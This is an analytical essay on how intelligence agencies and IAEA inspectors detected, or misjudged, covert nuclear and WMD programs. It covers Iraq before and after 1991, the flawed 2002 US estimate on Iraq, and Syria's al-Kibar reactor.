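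Procurement tracking might have helped, since Iraq bought a lot abroad. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) lists foreign-made calutron parts, coil winders for large electromagnets, and machine tools for making centrifuges, which belonged to parts of the program that were a surprise after the war. Governments did have some warning that Iraq was trying to buy parts for a bomb. In March 1990, customs officers at London's Heathrow airport seized electrical components bound for Iraq that were suitable for a nuclear detonator.

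A detonator part doesn't reveal how a country plans to enrich uranium, and a coil winder has many innocent uses. Someone had to compare Iraq's purchases, connect them to particular buildings and work out what process would need all of them. No agency is known to have done this successfully for the calutrons before the war.

Iraq's internal secrecy made such connections harder. FAS describes a program divided into isolated projects, with several names for the same location. The part that included weapon design was called Petrochemical Project 3. English spellings of Arabic names also varied, so an analyst could easily have filed reports on one site under two names.

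### How the program came to light in 1991

After the war the UN Security Council gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Iraq's declaration of April 27, 1991, listed only nuclear material that the IAEA already knew about. It named 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim, but none of the enrichment or weapons facilities. Before the first inspection began on May 15, Iraqis had buried most of the calutron equipment, dug it up again and driven it from site to site.

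After the war, an Iraqi engineer defected to American forces and told them about the calutrons and sites that Iraq had not declared. American analysts could then explain satellite images of large metal disks being moved, because calutron magnets have poles of that shape. As at Sverdlovsk, the images became much more useful once a human source suggested what to look for.

Inspectors also used the images to decide where to go. In June Kay's team tracked the equipment to military camps, where Iraqi officers repeatedly refused to let the team in. While some inspectors waited at a front gate, others photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) published photographs of Kay negotiating with the officers and of the huge magnet poles that inspectors eventually checked by hand. On July 7 Iraq issued a revised declaration that was much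 fuller but still incomplete.

The inspectors next needed proof of the program's purpose. In September, a team found a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force, held them for about six hours and, by their own later account, removed the weapon-design group's papers. The inspectors still secured enough documents to prove that the purpose of the Al Atheer site was to develop and produce nuclear weapons. On October 21, Iraq dropped its claim that the site was a materials production center.

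The detection lag was therefore about ten years, counting from the Israeli raid to the discovery of the calutrons. It might have been longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, because Iraq's defeat gave the IAEA its search powers.

Despite those inspection powers, Iraq kept parts of its centrifuge and weapon-design work hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programs, defected. Iraq then released a large amount of information and blamed him for having withheld it. His defection came four years after the first and still changed what was known about the program, even though Iraq was under some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted.

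The UN Security Council (1997) reported that joint teams had carried out more than 40 inspections since 1996 at sites with relevant capabilities and had detected no prohibited equipment, materials or activities. The IAEA warned in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide or disguise, and it distinguished between finding no indication of a program and showing that none existed. After the surprise of 1991, American analysts probably had that distinction in mind when they wrote their 2002 estimate.

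### What the Additional Protocol changed

Iraq's hidden program badly damaged confidence in safeguards. "What Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards," said Rafael Grossi, several years before he became the IAEA's director general. The agency started by using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples and requiring the designs of new facilities earlier. In 1997 it approved a model for a new kind of agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states sign in addition to their existing safeguards agreements. The table summarizes the main differences, as Baker describes them.

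| | Earlier safeguards agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Facilities that hold nuclear material, except mines, mills and certain waste sites | Also mines and mills, other buildings on nuclear sites, nuclear research without nuclear material, and factories for equipment such as centrifuges |
| Where inspectors can go | Declared facilities, and other places only through a special inspection | All the additional declared places, and almost any other location to take environmental samples |
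| Notice | At least 24 hours | 24 hours at the additional places, and two hours or less for some inspections at declared facilities |

The IAEA already had formal authority to conduct special inspections, but governments generally considered them appropriate only when it had credible evidence of a violation, and inspectors often needed access to get that evidence. The Additional Protocol lets them investigate on weaker grounds. However, a state that says it cannot provide access to an undeclared location may instead offer access to a neighboring one or another way to answer the inspectors' question.

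An Additional Protocol would probably have helped in Iraq, though more at some sites than at others. At Tuwaitha, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings next to the inspected ones, and inspectors could have asked to enter them. Iraq would also have had to declare its centrifuge factories or risk being caught in a much more specific lie. But Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat were separate sites, and inspectors could have asked to visit them only if something had drawn their attention there.

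### Why a 90 percent goal covers only declared sites

At declared facilities, the IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of enough of the most sensitive material to make a bomb. It relies partly on sampling. If a state has secretly emptied 10 of the 100 containers in a store, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty. They would have to open 36 to reach 99 percent, which is why the agency accepts a lower figure.

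The calculation works because inspectors know that there are 100 containers. Nobody has a list of a country's secret buildings to sample from, so the IAEA cannot calculate a detection rate for undeclared plants this way. Timing is a weakness even at declared sites. Iraq planned to take its reactor fuel just after an inspection, when the inspectors' latest measurements would have shown nothing wrong. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards, which suggests that the goal deters cheating there, though it may also encourage a determined state to build elsewhere.

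The IAEA depends on intelligence tips to find undeclared sites. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and Baker found that the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely with such tips. Iraq was the exception, because the Security Council had given inspectors special powers there. The IAEA also does its own analysis of satellite images, which it began using only in the 1990s, and of public information, but it has no method for finding undeclared sites that is as systematic as its checks on declared material.

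The Additional Protocol therefore gives inspectors a better way to investigate suspicions, but it does not guarantee that anyone will suspect a hidden program. Its record is good, though the evidence is limited. Baker found no known case of a state building or operating a secret fuel-cycle plant while the protocol was in force there, and inspectors did detect some undeclared nuclear activities in Iran. Many states have never adopted the protocol. Among the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force in 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

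## The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, while Congress debated military action, several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons. U.S. intelligence agencies had never devoted an NIE to the subject, according to the committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They had about three weeks for work that normally takes months, and they finished on October 1. Less than six months later, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, and investigators could search the country for the weapons the agencies had described.

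### What the agencies judged and what investigators found

The Pentagon and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group to carry out the search. Charles Duelfer, its head, writes in *Finding the Truth* that the group worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The presidential WMD Commission, chaired by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, compares the group's findings with the estimate in detail in *Case Study*, part of its 2005 report. The table draws on that study and on the declassified key judgments in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002).

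| Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | Dissent in the key judgments | Iraq Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department analysts saw no compelling case; the Department of Energy agreed about the program but not about the main evidence | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the program after 1991 |
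| Iraq had biological weapons, and most of its program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war | High | None | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992 |
| Iraq had chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, and had restarted production | High that it had weapons | None | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
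| Iraq had missiles that exceeded UN range limits | High | None | Correct |

The agencies were also right that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Investigators found dozens of chemical munitions, but Iraq had made all of them before 1991. The British Iraq Inquiry noted that Duelfer left open a small possibility that other weapons remained.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research came closest to the truth on the nuclear question. Its analysts thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain its nuclear capabilities, but they found too little evidence of a comprehensive weapons program and declined to predict when Iraq would have a bomb. Most agencies thought Iraq's new drones were probably for spreading biological agents, but the Air Force's intelligence director dissented because he thought their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance.

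The CIA's public paper was worded more firmly than the classified estimate. The CIA released it on October 4 with almost the same key judgments, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The classified text opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opened with "Iraq has continued". The commission attributed such changes to muddled drafting. The White House had asked in May for a public paper, so officials wrote the two documents separately and dropped caveats when they tried to make them match.

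### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. The agencies learned of the attempt in March 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment intercepted abroad. CIA analysts judged that the tubes were most likely meant as rotors for gas centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy, the US government's main authority on nuclear technology, thought they were more likely meant as bodies for an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's analysts and the IAEA agreed with the department's experts.

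The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, sided with the CIA. Its analysts thought the tubes' walls were too thick for rockets and their tolerances needlessly strict. Their judgment made the CIA more confident, but it was wrong. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's existing rockets, and Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it made the rockets from the same alloy. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the center's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not received the department's reports and did not know the dimensions.

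The CIA missed a chance to correct this mistake. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian model, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The size of the order also suggested that the tubes were not for centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy said that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many. The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances.

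All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in centrifuges. Most then treated this as "compelling evidence" that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, but a possible use doesn't establish the intended one, especially for dual-use equipment.

The Energy Department weakened its objection by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program anyway. It based this conclusion on other signs, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports of uranium deals in Africa, which the commission thought were flimsy. One Energy analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting." So the agencies could report broad agreement even though they disagreed about the main evidence.

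The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, although some details remained odd, such as Iraq accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while trying to import better ones. The investigators blamed bureaucratic inefficiency and fear, saying that engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets had tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong.

### Curveball

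The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He was seeking asylum abroad, and the foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not give American officers direct access to him. It passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the DIA that handled human sources. That office sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

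Nobody in the office checked whether Curveball could have known what he claimed to know. Its officers saw their job as passing on his reports and left analysts to judge his credibility. CIA analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible, but a chemical engineer could have made up a plausible description of a plant.

The agencies' language became firmer over time. In December 2000 they wrote that a single source's reporting suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make such agents in mobile units.

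Warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when an American official met him to look for medical signs that he had been near a biological accident. The tests were inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still leaned toward believing much of his story. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used. CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had built a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the images.

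The agencies cited several sources for the mobile plants, but apart from Curveball there were only three, and each provided one report. One later retracted his story. Another had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, so analysts started using it again in July.

Inside the CIA, the strongest objections came from officers who dealt with the foreign intelligence service. In the autumn of 2002, a division chief asked the service's representative for access to Curveball. The chief said the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. At a heated meeting on December 19, one of the chief's subordinates argued that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A biological weapons analyst defended him, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to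 her expertise.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. The division chief said he had warned Tenet and the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember the warning, and Tenet denied receiving it. The commission found no evidence that anyone had passed the doubts on to Powell.

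After the invasion, analysts traced Curveball's former supervisors and relatives. Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. Travel records confirmed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May and suspected that he had lied to gain asylum. The Iraq Survey Group examined two captured trailers that had looked like the mobile plants he had described and concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen.

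### The reported uranium purchase in Niger

The Niger story had much less influence on the estimate. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium deal. One supposedly quoted a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002.

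A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But he recalled that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss trade, which he had assumed meant uranium. Wilson's trip therefore provided some support for the suspicion that Iraq wanted uranium, but no evidence of a sale.

The agencies mentioned the reported uranium deal in the body of the estimate but left it out of the key judgments. The State Department's analysts called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", and only the Energy Department gave them much weight. Iraq already held about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected once a year. An uninspected supply would have been useful, but Iraq's main obstacle was that it could not enrich uranium.

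On October 9, 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. That month, State Department analysts warned other agencies that the documents might be fake. CIA analysts did not get copies for several months, yet they kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning the doubts. In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, President George W. Bush cited a British finding that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

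The IAEA recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. They had faulty letterheads and forged signatures, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun. The Iraq Survey Group later found evidence of only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. The offer came from a Ugandan businessman, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi told him that sanctions ruled out a purchase.

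### How a missing trace became evidence of hiding

Analysts had good reason to fear that they were missing something. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war. They had also underestimated its biological program, which they thought might have made up to 1,000 liters of agent. After 1995, Iraq admitted making more than 30,000 liters.

This experience made analysts reluctant to accept evidence that Iraq had disarmed. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to treat such claims as disinformation. In one memorandum about the mobile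 plants, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden."

A simple calculation shows the mistake. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that hidden plants exist, and a search would have a 30 percent chance of finding them if they did. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should become less confident:

(0.80 × 0.70) ÷ (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20) = 0.74

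The numerator is the chance that the plants exist and the search misses them. The denominator adds the chance that there are no plants. If the plants are so well hidden that the search has only a 5 percent chance of finding them, the analyst's confidence still falls after a failed search, but only to 79 percent. Five failed independent searches, each with a 30 percent chance of finding the plants, would lower it to 40 percent. Good concealment makes a failed search less informative, but the failure cannot justify more confidence that the plants exist.

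### Judgments stacked on other judgments

The commission used the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. The chemical weapons estimate is a clear example of this. In the spring of 2002, satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used around chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were part of new chemical shipments. They then inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces, and concluded from this that it must have restarted production.

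If each of these three inferences had an 80 percent chance of being right, assuming the previous one was right, the chance that all three were right would be about 51 percent. The actual probabilities are unknown. Readers of the key judgments could not see that the claim about production depended on all three inferences.

Even the apparent increase in shipments was doubtful. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The analysts did not know how much it had grown, so they may have mistaken more photographs for more activity. The agency responsible for satellite imagery later concluded that the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

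The stockpile estimate had a similar history. Earlier in 2002 the agencies had put the stockpile at 10 to 100 tons, based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons. The new range of 100 to 500 tons added assumptions about what Iraq could have produced since then. The drafters admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but did not make clear that their estimate started from gaps in Iraq's accounts.

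Curveball's fabricated reports of mobile biological weapons plants also made analysts more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons, though nobody had seen any. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity until those reports persuaded them otherwise. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

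### What inspectors reported before the invasion

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear search. In February 2003 Blix reported no evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons or significant programs, according to a summary in the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). He also cautioned that many old weapons remained unaccounted for, which neither proved nor ruled out that they existed.

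On March 7, ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear program. His teams had found nothing to suggest that the tubes were for anything except rockets, and he said the Niger documents were not authentic.

The US agencies did not revise the estimate. In January they had repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent in another NIE, and before the war the CIA kept suggesting that the rocket explanation was a cover story. The agencies had some reason to be cautious about the inspectors, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991 and they had been back for only a few months. But the IAEA's findings about the tubes and the documents did not depend on searching the whole country. American analysts could have checked the rocket specifications and the dates in the documents on their own.

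They also gave too little weight to what earlier inspections had achieved. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of three countries' nuclear intelligence, quotes a judgment that US intelligence could not or would not grasp that those inspections had succeeded. The Iraq Survey Group's findings support this view. Iraq had destroyed its stocks partly because the 1991 inspections were more intrusive than Saddam Hussein had expected.

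### How Iraq misled observers

Saddam's behavior gave outsiders good reason to suspect him. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons secretly, hid documents, obstructed inspectors and ended cooperation with them in 1998. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programs afterward. He may also have wanted his enemies to remain unsure whether he had weapons. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* attributes the American error partly to Iraq's deliberate obfuscation, meant to deter Iran.

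Duelfer thought that probably only six or seven senior officials had known of the decision to halt the programs. In December 2002 Saddam told his senior military officers that Iraq had no banned weapons. They were surprised, and many commanders apparently still believed Iraq had chemical weapons in reserve. A spy among the generals might therefore have confirmed the mistaken estimate in good faith.

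Iraq's ambiguity helps explain why the agencies suspected hidden weapons, but not why they misjudged the tubes or neglected the Niger documents. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2006 that better analysis might have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. The State Department's dissent supports his view, since even its analysts, who were the most skeptical, thought Iraq was making some nuclear effort.

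The commission largely agreed that the suspicion was reasonable. It criticized the agencies for producing no paper in 12 years on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. A less certain estimate might not have prevented the war, but it would have given policymakers more reason to take the inspectors' findings seriously.

### Analytic error or political pressure

The official inquiries mostly blamed the agencies' own work. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major key judgments either overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. The commission reached a similar view in 2005, after all the analysts it interviewed denied changing a judgment for political reasons.

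Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia before the war, argued in 2006 that political influence is usually indirect, and that analysts learn which conclusions will be welcome from the questions policymakers keep asking. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argued in 2011 that leaders are most motivated to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and need support for it. The Bush administration was in that position in the autumn of 2002.

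The timing gives some support to each explanation. Analysts raised their assessment of Iraq's biological program in 2000, before Bush took office, and the dispute over the tubes began in 2001, so the push for war cannot explain those early steps. But the large increase in the chemical stockpile estimate and the firmest claims about biological weapons came as war approached.

The commission's evidence also shows that the political climate mattered. Analysts expected a war in which American troops might face these weapons, so they leaned toward worst-case judgments without saying so in the estimate. In McClelland's terms, they lowered the threshold for an alarm. Some believed their managers would not welcome conclusions that departed from the consensus. The commission found no case of an analyst changing a judgment under political pressure, so it did not call this politicization. But it relied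 heavily on analysts' own accounts, and people may not notice how expectations affect their work.

Foreign intelligence services shared reports and sometimes relied on the same sources without knowing it. Their common belief that Iraq had banned weapons, which defenders of the agencies often cite, is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment than it seems. Their views also varied. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought the tubes could be suitable for centrifuges if modified, but noted that it had no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear program.

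Analytic error better explains the specific mistakes about the tubes, Curveball and Niger. The pressure of an approaching war probably made them harder to correct, but managers also resisted corrections after the invasion. Two CIA analysts who pressed for reassessments in late 2003 had to leave their unit, and one said his office director had accused him of "making waves".

### The reforms and the evidence for them

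The agencies soon changed how they handled sources. New rules required the agency that had collected a report to review the source's reliability before the report could go into an NIE. Collectors began joining the drafting earlier, and Defense HUMINT began attaching warnings to reports from known fabricators. In December 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform law that required agencies to set up ways of testing alternative explanations.

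The main analytic standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive defines terms such as "likely" and requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones. Had these rules applied in 2002, they would probably have exposed the dependence on Curveball and made analysts look more closely at Iraq's rockets, but they could not have supplied the missing evidence about Saddam's decisions.

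There is little public evidence that the directive has made estimates more accurate. ODNI reviews whether analysts follow the standards, but an estimate that follows them can still be wrong. No agency is known to have published a comparison of accuracy before and after 2007, and outsiders cannot easily make one because most estimates are classified. Agencies have also adopted the standards unevenly, and they still disagreed over confidence levels more than a decade after the directive appeared.

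Analysts could also have become more cautious without becoming more accurate. By 2007 they were applying a higher standard of proof to a suspected nuclear program in Syria.

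## Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

In the spring of 2007, US intelligence agencies concluded that a nondescript building in the desert of eastern Syria was a secret nuclear reactor. They were right, and they reached this conclusion before the reactor had run. The building stood in a canyon near the Euphrates River, close to a place called al-Kibar. (The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, after the surrounding province.)

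Much of what the public knows about the discovery comes from *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which unnamed officials showed reporters evidence they had selected and refused to discuss their sources. The account therefore probably shows the agencies at their best.

### From the first contacts to the Israeli strike

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
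| About 1997 | North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials begin to cooperate |
| 2001 | Construction probably begins; US agencies obtain their first information about the contacts |
| 2003 | US agencies judge that the contacts are probably nuclear but do not know where any work is going on |
| 2005 | They receive signs of a joint project somewhere in the Dair Alzour region |
| 2005 or 2006 | Analysts searching satellite images of the region notice a large building they cannot explain |
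| Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building identify it as a reactor |
| Early August 2007 | Syria finishes the outside of the pump house and the cooling pipeline |
| September 6, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroy the reactor |
| April 24, 2008 | US officials brief Congress and the press |
| May 24, 2011 | The IAEA concludes that the building was "very likely" a reactor |

The detection lag was about six years, from the start of construction in 2001 to the spring of 2007. Counting from the first contacts gives ten years, but early meetings between officials hardly amount to a program. For the last year or two, analysts were looking at the reactor building but did not know what it was.

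The margin was much shorter, with roughly three to five months between the agencies identifying the reactor and the earliest date it could have run. The pump house and pipeline were ready in early August, and after that the reactor needed no more construction that a satellite could see. The officials judged that Syria could have started it at any time from then on, although weeks and possibly months of testing were likely. Israel struck about a month after that earliest date. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has since said that Syria only had to load the fuel, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026).

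A bomb was further off. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces over a day. The IAEA put this one's power at 25 megawatts or more. If it had run for 300 days a year, it would have made

25 × 300 × 0.9 = 6,750 grams

That is a little less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA associates with one bomb. Syria would also have needed a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. A government considering an air strike had less time than these figures suggest, because bombing a reactor that has already run can scatter radioactive material.

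### How analysts identified the building

The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons, which allows natural, unenriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Carbon dioxide carries heat from the core to heat exchangers, where water absorbs it. At al-Kibar the water came from the Euphrates.

The reactor was hard to identify from above. When analysts first noticed the building, its exterior was already complete, and they could see no large electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system. Older satellite images helped little because the only good ones showed the building in much the same state. Syria had disguised the main hall's outline with thin walls and a light roof, and the canyon and an earth mound blocked the view from the ground.

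In 2007, intelligence agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras at different stages of construction. They showed the inside of the building, including a steel liner for the reactor vessel, the concrete vessel itself, and a pattern of vertical tubes in the top of the vessel for control rods and fuel.

Analysts then had to establish that the photographs came from this building. They compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite images. In one case they followed a crawlspace in an interior photograph to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, and found the same duct coming out of the same window in an overhead image. Some of the photographs were taken before Syria added the outer walls, when the building looked much like North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

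The reactor resembled the one at Yongbyon in more than outline. The tubes in the tops of the two reactors were arranged similarly, and the officials said that only North Korea had built gas-cooled graphite reactors in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that the basic design came from Calder Hall, an old British plant, and had long been available, so Syria might have copied it without help, which the resemblance alone could not rule out.

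The officials answered him by citing contacts between North Korea and Syria. Senior North Koreans from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor. A cargo from North Korea probably reached al-Kibar in 2006. The officials also showed an undated photograph of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant standing beside the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in front of a car with Syrian license plates.

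Satellite images showed where the building was, the pipes running up the canyon and the changes to the building's outline. Someone inside the building must have taken the interior photographs. That person may have worked for an intelligence agency, or an agency may have secretly obtained the pictures later. When reporters asked whether another country had provided them, an official would say only that the United States had "acquired" them. Officials also did not explain how they knew about the meetings and purchases, but they probably relied on human sources, intercepted communications or both.

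As in Iraq in 1991, inside information explained a picture that analysts could not interpret. But at al-Kibar it had also helped earlier, when analysts used reports of a project in the region to decide where to point the satellites.

### High confidence in the reactor, low confidence in the weapons program

The agencies gave Bush four judgments, each with its own confidence level.

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the strike | Basis |
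|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched the satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterward | The similar design, shipments and visits to the region |
| The reactor was meant to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low | The lack of any other plausible use |

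The analysts had told Bush they believed Syria had a weapons program. An official explained to reporters that "low" in the last judgment described how much evidence the analysts had, not how sure they were. The analysts could think of no reason except weapons for Syria to accept such expense and political risk. The reactor had no power lines or equipment for generating electricity, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had.

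However, the evidence did not cover several parts of a weapons program. The officials knew of no plant near al-Kibar that could separate plutonium, and one of them agreed with a reporter that the reactor made no sense without one. They had detected no work on a weapon, and they had nothing to share about where Syria would get its uranium. One official called the distinction between evidence and assessment a lesson from earlier experience, presumably the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq.

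The distinction was sound but hard to convey. Reporters kept returning to it during the briefing, and one asked whether the Americans had told Israel about their low confidence. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), released the same day, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but left out the confidence levels. The wording was consistent with the agencies' view, but someone who read only the statement would not have known how little direct evidence supported it.

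American officials had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of military force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable the reactor before it ran. The split judgment suited this policy. The agencies could prove that Syria had an undeclared reactor, which was enough to demand that it stop. To justify an immediate American attack, the administration would probably have had to say what the reactor was for, and its evidence was weakest on that point. The officials did not say how much this influenced Bush. They said the Israelis, who discussed the options with them, considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to Israel's existence and wanted a different approach. According to the officials, Israel neither asked for nor received American approval for the strike.

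The two governments could therefore share much of the same intelligence and still choose differently. Israel did not need proof of a weapons program to decide that letting the reactor start was too risky.

### How analysts and inspectors tested the finding

Before the strike, the agencies tested their conclusion against other explanations. Analysts found no fuel tanks or turbines, which an oil-fired power station would have needed, and no pipes leading away from the site, which an irrigation or water-treatment works would have needed. They also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor in Syria for its own use, and decided that it was probably working for cash. Bush had restricted access to the information, with the CIA at the center of the work. That helped keep the secret but limited the number of analysts who could challenge the conclusion.

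Syria had removed much of the evidence by the time reviewers outside the US government could examine it. After the strike, workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins and took out equipment. On October 10 they blew up what remained, and by the end of the month they had buried the site. The demolition briefly helped analysts because it exposed reinforced concrete structures that matched the interior photographs.

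President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the building was "related to the military" and that Syria had no interest in nuclear activity, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). He pointed out that the site had no air defenses. Syrian officials later told the IAEA that the building had been connected with missiles and that the area lacked the electricity, skilled people and treated water for a reactor.

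The IAEA received the allegations only in 2008, and its inspectors visited the site that June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how the agency tested Syria's explanation. The review was not fully independent, because it used images from the governments that had made or supported the accusation. But the agency also studied commercial satellite images, bought a radar image of the ruins and collected its own samples.

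The water system was strong evidence against the Syrian account. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian treatment plant about five kilometers away, but it laid a pipe to that plant only after the bombing. Before then, one pipe took river water to the building and another returned it downstream, as a reactor's cooling system would. The pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not have needed them. Inspectors also found buried high-voltage equipment in the area that supposedly lacked electricity.

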